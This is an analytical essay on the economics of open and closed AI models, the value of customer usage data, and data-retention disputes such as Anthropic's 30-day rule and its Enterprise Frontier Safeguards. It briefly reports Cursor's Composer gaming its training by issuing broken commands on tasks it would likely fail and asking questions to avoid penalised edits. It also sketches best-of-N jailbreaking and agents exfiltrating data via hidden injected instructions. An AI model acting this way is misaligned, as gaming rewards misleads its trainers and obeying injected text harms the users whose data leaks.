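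The old models would also lose their price advantage, but more slowly. Suppose an open model does a job for a tenth of the closed price and its running cost stays the same. If the closed price for that level of ability fell by 40% a year, as Zhu found for list prices, it would reach the open model's price in four and a half years. If closed labs cut prices fivefold a year, in line with the lower estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, it would take less than a year and a half. Until then, an insurer that summarizes its claims with an old open model would have little reason to go back to a closed one.

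## What customers' data is worth to a model developer

An insurer that switches from Claude to a model on its own machines for summarizing claims stops paying Anthropic for that work. Anthropic also stops receiving the claims, so it can't learn from them even with the insurer's permission. Losing this data matters more if a developer can learn a lot from observing its model in use and can't learn the same things elsewhere.

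### How use can improve a model

Suppose a model summarizes an insurance claim but leaves out that the roof was damaged before the storm. A claims handler notices, adds the missing fact and files the summary. A developer with permission can use this record in several ways.

A developer can compare versions of a model by counting how often claims handlers correct each version's summaries. If handlers correct 30% of one version's summaries and 25% of the next version's, on similar claims, the newer version is probably better. But to find out why summaries fail, a person or another model has to read the claims. The developer might discover that the model often misses facts in attached inspection reports. It could then turn fifty such claims into a test and run it on every new model before release.

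The developer can also train on the correction, adjusting the weights to make the model more likely to write the handler's version when given that claim. Or it can show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Those predictions then serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. The developer can also skip the reward model and score each piece of work by whether the user accepted it.

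An acceptance is a single yes or no, but training on it still takes the text. In the standard method, called policy gradient, the weights change in the direction given by the average of

reward × gradient of log(probability of the output, given the input).

A customer's yes-or-no click supplies the reward, but the developer also needs the input and output texts to calculate the gradient, which is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely after that input. With a thousand clicks alone, the developer can work out how often the model succeeds but not how to change it.

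| Use of the record | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing two model versions | Accept or reject, and which version wrote the answer |
| Understanding failures | The input and the answer |
| Building a test | The input and a way to judge answers |
| Training on corrections | The input and the corrected answer |
| Training on preferences | The input, the answers and the user's choice |
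| Reinforcement learning from acceptance | The input, the answer, and accept or reject |

### What developers gained

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published some of the clearest results. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example in which the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

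The policy gradient method requires outputs from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

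The gains were smaller for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of use into a new version. In tests comparing versions on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties in training. Cursor discarded attempts that contained a broken command, so Composer started issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead, because it lost no points for code it didn't write.

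Corrections produced a larger improvement at Tencent Cloud. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded each piece of code as it stood when the company's programmers moved on from it, whether or not they had used the model's suggestion. Another model trimmed this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters removed errors, passwords and personal information. After the model was trained on 50,000 of these examples, the share of its suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months.

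This compared results over time, while the team also kept improving how it selected the data. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, as Cursor's did. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so Tencent's programmers got more usable code. The gain carried over to users outside the company, whose acceptance rate rose from 25% to 37.6%.

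Training on a weaker signal can make a model worse, as Meta's experiment showed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so collecting the training set of a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, took roughly 100 million messages. In a live test, the version of the chatbot trained most strongly with this reward model received 28% more hearts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with some answers ending in lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", but scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

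Programmers have to make their code work, so their corrections to a model's code usually contain information the model lacked. A heart reaction mostly shows that somebody liked the reply. Business use produces many useful corrections, though Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final version may itself be a quick fix.

### When more users make a lasting lead

The economic argument for collecting this data is that a model with more users gets better, which attracts still more users, until competitors can't catch up. Hagiu and Wright (2020) model this process in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. In their model, a product's value to a customer is its stand-alone quality plus a learned quality f(N), which grows with N, the number of past periods in which the firm won the customers. Two firms compete on price in every period, and either may sell below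 cost to attract customers and learn from them.

To find out who wins, calculate for each firm

A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …],

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next period counts relative to the current one. A is a weighted average of the firm's present and future learned quality if it won every customer from now on. The newcomer wins if its stand-alone quality exceeds the leader's by at least the leader's A minus its own.

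Say the leader has learned all it can, which is worth 10 points, and the newcomer starts from zero. With δ at 0.9, the result depends heavily on how the newcomer learns:

| What the newcomer can learn | Extra stand-alone quality it needs to win |
|---|---|
| 10 points over 20 periods | 6.0 points |
| 10 points over 5 periods | 2.6 points |
| 16 points over 8 periods | None |

A newcomer that learns quickly can overcome a ten-point deficit with a product only 2.6 points better, because it can afford to charge very little while it catches up. Data protects a leader best when learning takes a long time and keeps improving the product.

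If other companies host an open-weight developer's model, those companies see the requests, so the developer's N stays at zero however popular the model becomes. In the example, the developer would then need the full ten points of extra quality. DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by running its own service.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright say one reason a data advantage fades is that more data soon stops improving the product. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so Nest's head start didn't keep competitors away. Dong and colleagues found no such limit when they increased their data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, though they tested only Python code and measured how closely the model's text matched a reference answer. But even 200,000 examples is a small amount compared with the number of requests a product can receive. Tencent's 10,000 daily users sent about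 2.7 million requests a day, so a competitor with a hundredth of those users would still receive about 27,000 a day.

Data also loses value as models change. Cursor's records of which suggestions users accept or reject are best used within hours, and a correction is worth little if the next model no longer makes the mistake. Tests and examples of rare cases stay useful longer, and the rare cases matter most where an occasional failure is very expensive. Competitors can also use distillation to copy some improvements without the data.

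The value of customer data also depends on whose product it improves. If lessons from one customer improve the product for all customers, the leader becomes more attractive to new ones. Lessons that help only the customer who supplied them give that customer a reason to stay, but don't help the leader compete for others. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, puts customized company models, such as those in ChatGPT Enterprise, in the second group because what they learn doesn't reach the general model. In the formal model, the winning firm also earns less from this kind of learning, because customers foresee becoming tied to the firm and demand a lower price at the start.

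Tencent's results with outside users show that lessons can carry over between customers when a developer is allowed to pool them. It is less clear whether this creates lasting leads. The think tank ICLE, which is skeptical of antitrust intervention, says there are few empirical studies of data network effects and little evidence for the theory.

### Substitutes for business data

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and their models still lead, so there is good reason to doubt that they need that data. They have several other sources of training data.

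Consumers' data is the largest substitute for business customers' data. Anthropic can train on consumers' chats and coding sessions if their settings allow it, according to its *Data policies*. On April 24, 2026, Microsoft's GitHub began using data from individual subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out. It excludes its Business and Enterprise plans. A freelance programmer on an individual plan may do much the same work as an employee on a business plan, so for coding, consumers' data is probably a close substitute.

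A developer can also train models on data from its own staff. GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many programmers and could do the same, but they employ far fewer insurance adjusters, so their staff would provide less data on that kind of work.

Some of the text people write with AI models ends up on the public web, where developers later collect it for training. People tend to check that the text is right before publishing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included text people had made with GPT-3. Open-weight developers can collect the same pages, so this source gives closed labs no advantage over them.

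Paid experts can write examples and judge answers, and Meta still relied on them to teach helpfulness and safety in the experiment with hearts. Developers can also have models generate synthetic data, or build simulated work environments where a model practices realistic tasks. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and says this has worked very well, partly because a computer is easy to simulate.

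The person giving the instructions is harder to imitate. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to train a model on people's follow-up messages. For complex reasoning, it found no open collection of real conversations, so it simulated users who asked math questions and pointed out mistakes. That works for math because existing data already marked the wrong steps, but most insurance disputes have no such labels.

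Having a lot of related data doesn't always help. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Google had an enormous number of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder argued that none of them showed how a person replies when a software agent proposes a time. A developer could get those replies only by deploying such an agent.

### What business customers have that others lack

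Dong and colleagues argue that most professional knowledge is never published. An insurer knows which claims it reopened, which ones it lost in court and when its senior adjusters ignore the written rules. A paid expert could write a convincing claim file but couldn't supply the real outcome, which may take a year to arrive. As agents take on longer jobs, records like these should become more useful. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because they will be judging a finished result. It will also be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps made the result good or bad.

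The labs want some of this data, and they have offered money for it. Since December 2024, OpenAI has given free tokens to some organizations that share their API inputs and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*. The current limits are a million tokens a day on large models and ten million on small ones, and OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists GPT-5.6 Terra among the small ones. A firm that used all ten million each day as input to Terra would save about $7,300 a year at July's price of $2 per million. That might interest a start-up, but it would cover only 0.02% of AT&T's 45 billion daily tokens.

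OpenAI doesn't offer this arrangement to Enterprise customers. It offers firms up to seven free test runs a week and lower prices on some of the resulting models in exchange for the data they use to test or fine-tune its models. Such data typically comes with correct answers or a scoring method, so it is likely worth more to OpenAI than ordinary traffic.

Anthropic asks for coding data in particular. Firms that join its Development Partner Program let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions and store them for up to two years, according to *About the Development Partner Program*. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants a discount, including $0.09 per million tokens read from the cache, but the current terms list no discount.

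These offers are too small to suggest that labs are desperate for business data, though labs may pay large customers more in private deals. SpaceX agreed to a much larger price in June 2026, when it said it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. The Decoder says the deal was meant to help SpaceX's AI division catch up in coding. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) predicts that SpaceX will use Cursor's coding data and usage records to improve its Grok models. But SpaceX was also paying for a popular product, its customers and its engineers, so the value of the data can't be worked out from the price.

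The labs seem able to build general ability into their models without most of their business customers' data. The data is more useful to them for professional work where results come late and stay private, which is also the work they want to sell agents for.

### When the customer does the learning

A firm can use the same methods on an open model and keep the improvement. Tencent did this in the experiment above, starting from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. DeepSeek saw none of the programmers' corrections, so it gained nothing from them. Harvey and Thomson Reuters have also specialized open models for their own products.

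The tools are becoming easier to get. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to reproduce Cursor's approach with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. The method in *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) uses an agent's idle time to repair its earlier attempts, check the repairs and train the model on them.

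One difficulty for small firms is that each task happens once and produces one piece of feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model try the task again from a saved copy and score the new attempts itself, using the user's one judgment as a reference point. This improved versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that are small enough for a firm to host cheaply, including on tasks the models hadn't seen before.

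The volume of use still matters for telling whether a change worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%, at the usual 5% significance level, a firm needs about 33,000 answers from each version. An insurer with a million claim summaries a month would have enough in two days, while a company with 10,000 tasks a year would need more than six years. Detecting a jump as large as Tencent's would take only about 330 answers from each version, which even the small company could collect in a month.

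Inference providers sell this kind of specialization as a service. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialized on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. The provider has to handle that data, so the customer keeps the gain only if its contract guarantees it.

Christian Catalini expects most company AI budgets to end up in specialized systems of this kind. He thinks the best claims-handling model needs the insurer's past records, its experts' judgments and data on which decisions turned out well, but doesn't have to lead any public benchmark. The insurer can reuse these materials when a better open model comes out. It would have to repeat the training, but the corrected summaries and the tests would still work.

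## Why customers hold their data back, and what open weights change

An insurer's corrected claim summaries are worth most to it while nobody else can learn from them. Sending them to an outside company creates several risks that people tend to lump together as "privacy". The company might train a model on the summaries or store them. A hacker might steal the stored copy, or a court might demand it. The company might also use what it learns about the business to compete with the insurer. A contract can address one of these risks without addressing the others.

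### Four different fears

A model trained on an insurer's files could repeat a passage from them to another user, though this is unlikely for text that appears only once in the training data. It is more likely to get slightly better at handling claims for every insurer that uses it. A promise not to train on the files covers both cases.

Such a promise still lets the lab store the text, and for some customers storage alone is a problem. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts.

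Stored text can also end up with people whom neither the customer nor the lab had in mind. In May 2025, the federal court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT and API logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep.

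Customers also fear that a lab will compete with them, which it can do without reading their prompts. IT Brew reports that Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear sees open models as a way to avoid the risk of a lab building a competing software product. If a software company's token use triples in six months, the lab can tell from its billing records that the company has probably found something people want. ZDR doesn't hide this, because it removes prompts and outputs from the lab's records but not usage statistics or invoices. Anthropic's Claude Code already competes with Cursor, which also sells access to Claude. This isn't evidence that Anthropic learned anything from Cursor's data, because coding was an obvious market to enter.

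| Fear | Promise not to train | ZDR | Open model on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the data | Covers it, if the lab keeps its word | Leaves nothing stored to train on | Removes it |
| Storage by an outsider | No help | Covers it, with exceptions | Removes it |
| Theft or a court's demand | No help | Removes the lab's copy | Removes the lab's copy, but not the firm's own logs |
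| A competing product | Little help | Hides content but not usage | Hides both, but the lab can still build the product |

### What the contracts promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business data without permission, and OpenAI's promise has covered its API since March 1, 2023. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse.

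Anthropic's default is less clear. Its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except with its most capable models, but its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30 days the standard setting. A customer without a ZDR agreement should plan on 30 days.

Consumers get weaker terms from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI and Google used conversations in ChatGPT and the Gemini app for training unless the user turned this off. Under Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API, the company could use anything sent through the free version to improve its products, and its human reviewers could read it. Google did not use paying customers' prompts this way, but logged them for a limited time to detect abuse. An employee who pastes a claim file into a personal account therefore gives up protections that the firm may have paid for.

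OpenAI and Anthropic each have to approve a business before it can use ZDR. Anthropic doesn't include it in the standard Claude for Enterprise plan, and offers it for Claude Code only to "qualified accounts". A bank with a large contract will find it easier to get than a company with ten employees.

### What zero data retention leaves out

A firm with ZDR can still leave a lot of text with the lab, mostly through features that must store data to work. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests at once without an immediate answer, for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Its older form of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR, usually doesn't block these features, so a programmer can use them without noticing that the agreement doesn't cover them.

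OpenAI's exceptions include the data that customers use to fine-tune and test its models, which it keeps until they delete it. This affects the firms with the most to protect. An insurer that wants to adapt GPT to its own claims has to leave its corrected summaries on OpenAI's servers, at least during training. With an open-weight model, it can do the training on its own machines.

Zero data retention (ZDR) often doesn't cover the products that office staff use. Anthropic, for example, excludes Claude for Excel and the chat interfaces of its Teams and Enterprise plans.

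Both labs also make exceptions for suspected misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under ZDR. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check whether a request looks harmful. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

Customers can easily overlook the data they give a lab through feedback. Anthropic lists user data from feedback and bug reports among the possible training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An employee who reports a bad answer may therefore give the lab text that it wouldn't otherwise have trained on.

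### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved users. It put both in a new category, Covered Models, and required customers to let their prompts and outputs be stored for at least 30 days. The rule applied wherever Anthropic offered the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

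Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that using either model voided a firm's zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Firms could keep their agreements by staying with older Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. They could also open a separate workspace for Fable 5, but everything sent from that workspace lost ZDR, whichever model received it. Forrester also pointed out that a software supplier could switch its product to Fable 5 overnight, bringing customers' data under the rule before they had decided whether to use the model themselves.

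Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 92% (1 − 0.995^500). Keeping past requests lets a system link these attempts to one attacker, which it can't do if it checks each request separately and then discards it. Anthropic also wanted to catch thieves using stolen customer accounts, whose individual requests may look like normal work.

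The company said it would not train on the stored data. By default, none of its staff could read it. A small group of approved reviewers could see conversations in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. When customers used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, Amazon or Google stored their data instead of Anthropic.

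Many customers still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a company have a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract, so the article's claim that storing the data would violate the GDPR is too sweeping. But a law firm's duties to its clients can be stricter than the GDPR, and Anthropic acknowledged that regulated companies found the retention requirement difficult.

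### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's retreat

On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described Private Safety Processing, a system that keeps a customer's prompts and outputs on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems search this text for patterns of misuse and send the company only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it.

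Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It works in four steps:

1. Claude answers a request, and the prompt and answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer can encrypt them with its own key.
2. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for patterns across sessions and accounts.
3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
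4. The customer's own security staff look up the conversations, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic.

OpenAI's announcement put pressure on Anthropic but can't have prompted EFS. Security experts from eight members of a financial industry group had already spent months helping Anthropic design it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic also had to consider investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the company was responding to complaints about cost, data and refusals shortly before it expected to publish its stock-market filing.

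### How far the new system has spread

EFS was not ready in September. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary ZDR. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on November 23, again only for eligible customers. The next day, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had EFS in place. Anthropic has not announced how many customers have it.

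Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, lists the services that support EFS: Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. The list doesn't include Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic had also promised in September.

The beta has some drawbacks. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and for moving the data. On Anthropic's own API, firms that use EFS can't submit batch jobs or run Anthropic's managed agents. If they encrypt the data with their own key, they also lose structured outputs, which force a Covered Model's answers into a fixed format that other software can read.

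The word "drops" in Willing's title is therefore too strong. In early December, a ZDR customer without EFS or special permission still had to accept 30-day storage to use any Fable model, including the newest, Fable 5.2. For customers with EFS, the logs still exist, but in their own storage. A firm that previously had ordinary ZDR now holds a record of its prompts and answers that it may never have kept before, and a hacker can steal that record or a court can demand it from the firm.

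### What the dispute was about

The Fable 5 case shows that large customers care enough about control of their data to turn down a lab's best model, and that they can get a lab to change its policy within three months. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic needs their data to train models. The rule banned training on the data and usually required deletion after 30 days, so it would have been of little use to a company that wanted training data. Anthropic also gave up possession of the data but kept the monitoring, which fits its stated reason for the rule. This doesn't prove its motives, since a lab might give up something it wanted because customers insisted.

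Anthropic did hope to learn from the data. Forrester lists better safeguards, including fewer false alarms, among the purposes of the 30-day rule. False alarms were a problem for customers because Fable 5 could pass a harmless question about biology or security to a weaker model. Under EFS, Anthropic can't train its safety classifiers on the data either, according to Pogorelec. So customers' privacy makes it harder for the lab to improve its safeguards, rather than the model's abilities.

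The episode is also weak evidence that worries about data lead customers to switch to open models. Microsoft and the banks could stay on older Claude models with ZDR or buy from OpenAI, and the accounts of the dispute don't describe any of them moving to an open model. Anthropic may therefore have kept many of those customers.

### A promise that customers can hardly check

When an insurer sends a claim to a closed lab, the lab's computers have to process the readable text. The insurer can't see whether the lab copies the text while processing it, or what happens to the copy. With EFS, the customer can log every time the lab's systems read the stored conversations, but not what happens on the lab's servers while Claude is writing the answer.

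An insurer could test whether a lab trains on its data by inventing a claimant with a random nine-digit reference number, repeating both in thousands of prompts, and asking each new model for the number. A model not trained on the number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it right on the first guess, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the lab had used the prompts for training. A wrong answer would prove very little, because labs often filter personal details out of training data and a model can learn from a text without memorizing it. A lab could also use the insurer's claims only for tests, which would leave no trace in the weights.

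Customers therefore have to rely mainly on the lab's incentives. A lab that cares only about money will keep its promise if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from breaking the promise.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year. If secret training on business data would earn it an extra $500 million, and discovery would cost it a tenth of a year's revenue, or $6.8 billion, then breaking the promise would lose money at any chance of discovery above about 7%. The real chance would probably be much higher, because many employees would have to know about the training, any of them could tell a journalist, and a lawsuit could force the company to hand over its records. Outside auditors also check security controls, but they only sample a company's procedures and can't rule out a secret copy.

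The gain is probably modest as well, because labs have many substitutes for business data. Deliberate cheating is therefore unlikely, especially shortly before a stock-market listing. The formula doesn't cover accidents, such as a bug that writes confidential prompts to the wrong log.

Customers have more reason to worry that a lab will openly change its terms than that it will secretly break them. In June, Anthropic announced that its best new model came with different terms, and customers who had built their plans around ZDR had to choose between keeping their ZDR agreement and using the model. OpenAI has reserved a similar power in its API terms. With written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's content, encrypted, on its own infrastructure. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also have people review content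 that its classifiers flag. Nobody can attach new data terms to a copy of an open model that a firm has already downloaded.

### Who receives the text

Downloadable weights don't protect any data by themselves. The protection depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Outside companies that handle the text | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lab's own service | The lab | The lab's contract and reputation |
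| Closed model on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | A contract with a company it may already use |
| Open model at a domestic inference provider | The provider, and any gateway | A contract under its own country's law, and the ability to switch provider |
| Open model at its developer's service in China | The developer | A contract that is hard to enforce from abroad |
| Open model on the firm's own machines | None | Its own security |

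Self-hosting is the only option here that doesn't require a firm to rely on a provider's promises about its data. The weights can't send anything to the developer, but the software around them can, so the firm has to check what it downloads and restrict the software's internet access. Agents need particular care because they may have permission to search the web or send email. An agent that reads a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions could send confidential text to the attacker, whether the model is open or closed.

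Self-hosting can also make data easier to steal if the firm's servers are less secure than Anthropic's. This may be why some executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues preferred closed models for security reasons.

**A domestic inference provider** makes the same kind of promise as a frontier lab but may be smaller, with less to lose from a scandal and fewer people checking it. But a provider that doesn't train general models gains less from customers' text, and its customers can leave more easily because a competitor can host the same model. A firm that stops trusting Anthropic can get the same model through Amazon Bedrock, but if it objects to the model's own terms, as many did in June, it has to give up the model.

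Bedrock removes much of the privacy advantage of inference providers. Amazon handles the data and, under EFS, runs the safety monitoring, so customers' text never has to leave Amazon's cloud. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can therefore use Claude without trusting another company. Moving to an open model at an unfamiliar provider could let more companies see its data.

**A Chinese developer's own service** is the worst choice for a Western firm with confidential data, even though the model may be identical to one on an American server. In its 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek said that it stored data from users of its own service in China and could use it to improve its models. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence services. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log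 entries that included chat histories and secret keys. A firm that runs DeepSeek's model at an American provider avoids these risks, as long as the provider doesn't pass the requests on.

For companies outside the United States, American labs raise a milder form of the same concern. Willing distinguishes between how long a supplier keeps data and which country's authorities can reach it. OpenAI lets approved customers choose where it stores their data, at a 10% surcharge on models released since March 2026. It offers ten storage regions but can also run models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian firm can therefore have its data stored in Canada, but OpenAI may process the text elsewhere. Even in Europe, OpenAI is still an American company subject to American courts. If a Canadian or European provider runs an open model instead, both the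 computers and the company can be under local law.

Complete control is expensive for small firms. For the company with 10,000 tasks a year in the earlier example, hosting its own model would cost almost $20 more per task than it saves. Few companies would pay that for support tickets, though a law firm might for its most sensitive cases. An insurer with a million summaries a month would save money by hosting the model itself, so it would get the extra privacy at no added cost.

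## Why revenue can grow while market share falls

An insurer that moves its claim summaries to its own machines takes revenue away from a closed lab. The lab's total can still rise that month if other customers buy enough more. Two numbers decide the outcome:

lab's revenue = total spending on models × lab's share of that spending.

Revenue rises whenever the market grows faster than the share shrinks. In the opening example, spending triples in two years while the closed labs' share falls from 90% to 60%, so their revenue doubles (3 × 60/90 = 2). If spending then grows by only 20% in the third year and their share falls to 45%, their revenue drops by 10% (1.2 × 45/60 = 0.9).

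| | Start | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 billion | $300 billion | $360 billion |
| Closed labs' share | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Closed labs' revenue | $90 billion | $180 billion | $162 billion |

The labs' revenue doubles while they lose 30 points of market share, but falls in a year when they lose only 15. The market grows by 20% that year, so the labs need at least 50% of it (60% / 1.2) to keep earning $180 billion, and their share drops from 60% to 45%.

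The formula uses the share of spending, not the share of tokens. On Vercel's gateway, closed models' share of spending fell from about 96% in June 2026 to 86% in August. If total spending on the gateway rose by more than 12% over that period, closed developers earned more there in August than in June. Spending probably did rise that much, since token volume grew by 59% in July alone.

Total spending and the closed labs' share of it also affect each other, because a firm that moves a job to a cheaper open model reduces both. The market can therefore look smaller even when firms are doing more work with AI.

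### Hiding a loss or making up for it

To find out whether open models hurt the labs, one has to compare their revenue with what they would have earned without open models. In the example they earn $180 billion after two years. The comparison depends on how large the market would have been if open models had not existed and the labs had kept their 90%:

| Total spending without open models | Labs' revenue without open models | Effect of open models on the labs |
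|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $270 billion | $90 billion lost |
| $250 billion | $225 billion | $45 billion lost |
| $200 billion | $180 billion | None |
| $150 billion | $135 billion | $45 billion gained |

In the first row, the market would have tripled even without open models, perhaps because models improved or because firms learned to use agents. Growth then hides the labs' loss but doesn't reduce it. In the third row, open models cause half of the market's growth, which offsets all the revenue the labs lost to them. The labs would report $180 billion in all four cases, so rising revenue is not evidence for the more optimistic rows.

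A larger market helps the labs only if some of the extra spending reaches them, as when a firm brings its hardest new tasks to Claude. If a firm uses DeepSeek for a task it would never have paid Anthropic to do, and the task stays with DeepSeek, total spending rises and Anthropic's share falls, but Anthropic's revenue stays the same. Open models might also force the labs to cut prices, and customers might then buy so many more tokens that the labs earn more than before.

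### How much more customers have to buy

Economists measure how use responds to a price cut with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises the seller's revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

After the 41% fall in Ramp's effective price, customers paid 59 cents for what had cost a dollar. To bring in the same revenue, the labs had to sell 69% more tokens (1/0.59 = 1.69).

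If the elasticity stays constant, a price cut multiplies revenue by

(new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity).

For a 41% cut, this gives:

| Elasticity | Rise in tokens sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | −39% |
| 0.55 | 34% | −21% |
| 1 | 69% | None |
| 1.11 | 80% | +6% |
| 2 | 187% | +69% |

A customer with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of 1, because it spends the same amount whatever tokens cost. Uber, whose AI bill is flat, and AT&T, which plans to freeze its employees' spending, are close to this case. Price cuts don't reduce what such customers pay, but the labs can't grow by selling to them either.

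Steady revenue after a price cut can also mean lower profit, since the lab has to run its models more to earn the same amount. Suppose a lab sells 100 units of work at $1 each, and each unit costs $0.40 to provide. It keeps $60. After a 41% price cut, it has to sell 169 units to bring in the same $100, and it keeps only $32. To keep $60, it would have to sell more than three times as many units as before, unless its costs fell too.

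### Measured elasticities

Elasticity is hard to measure mainly because better models cost more and also attract more use. A simple comparison of cheap and expensive models therefore makes customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices on OpenRouter. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day.

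Comparing different models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences between models raised it to 1.08. The paper's preferred estimate, 1.11, also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity. At that value a price cut raises revenue slightly, but the standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

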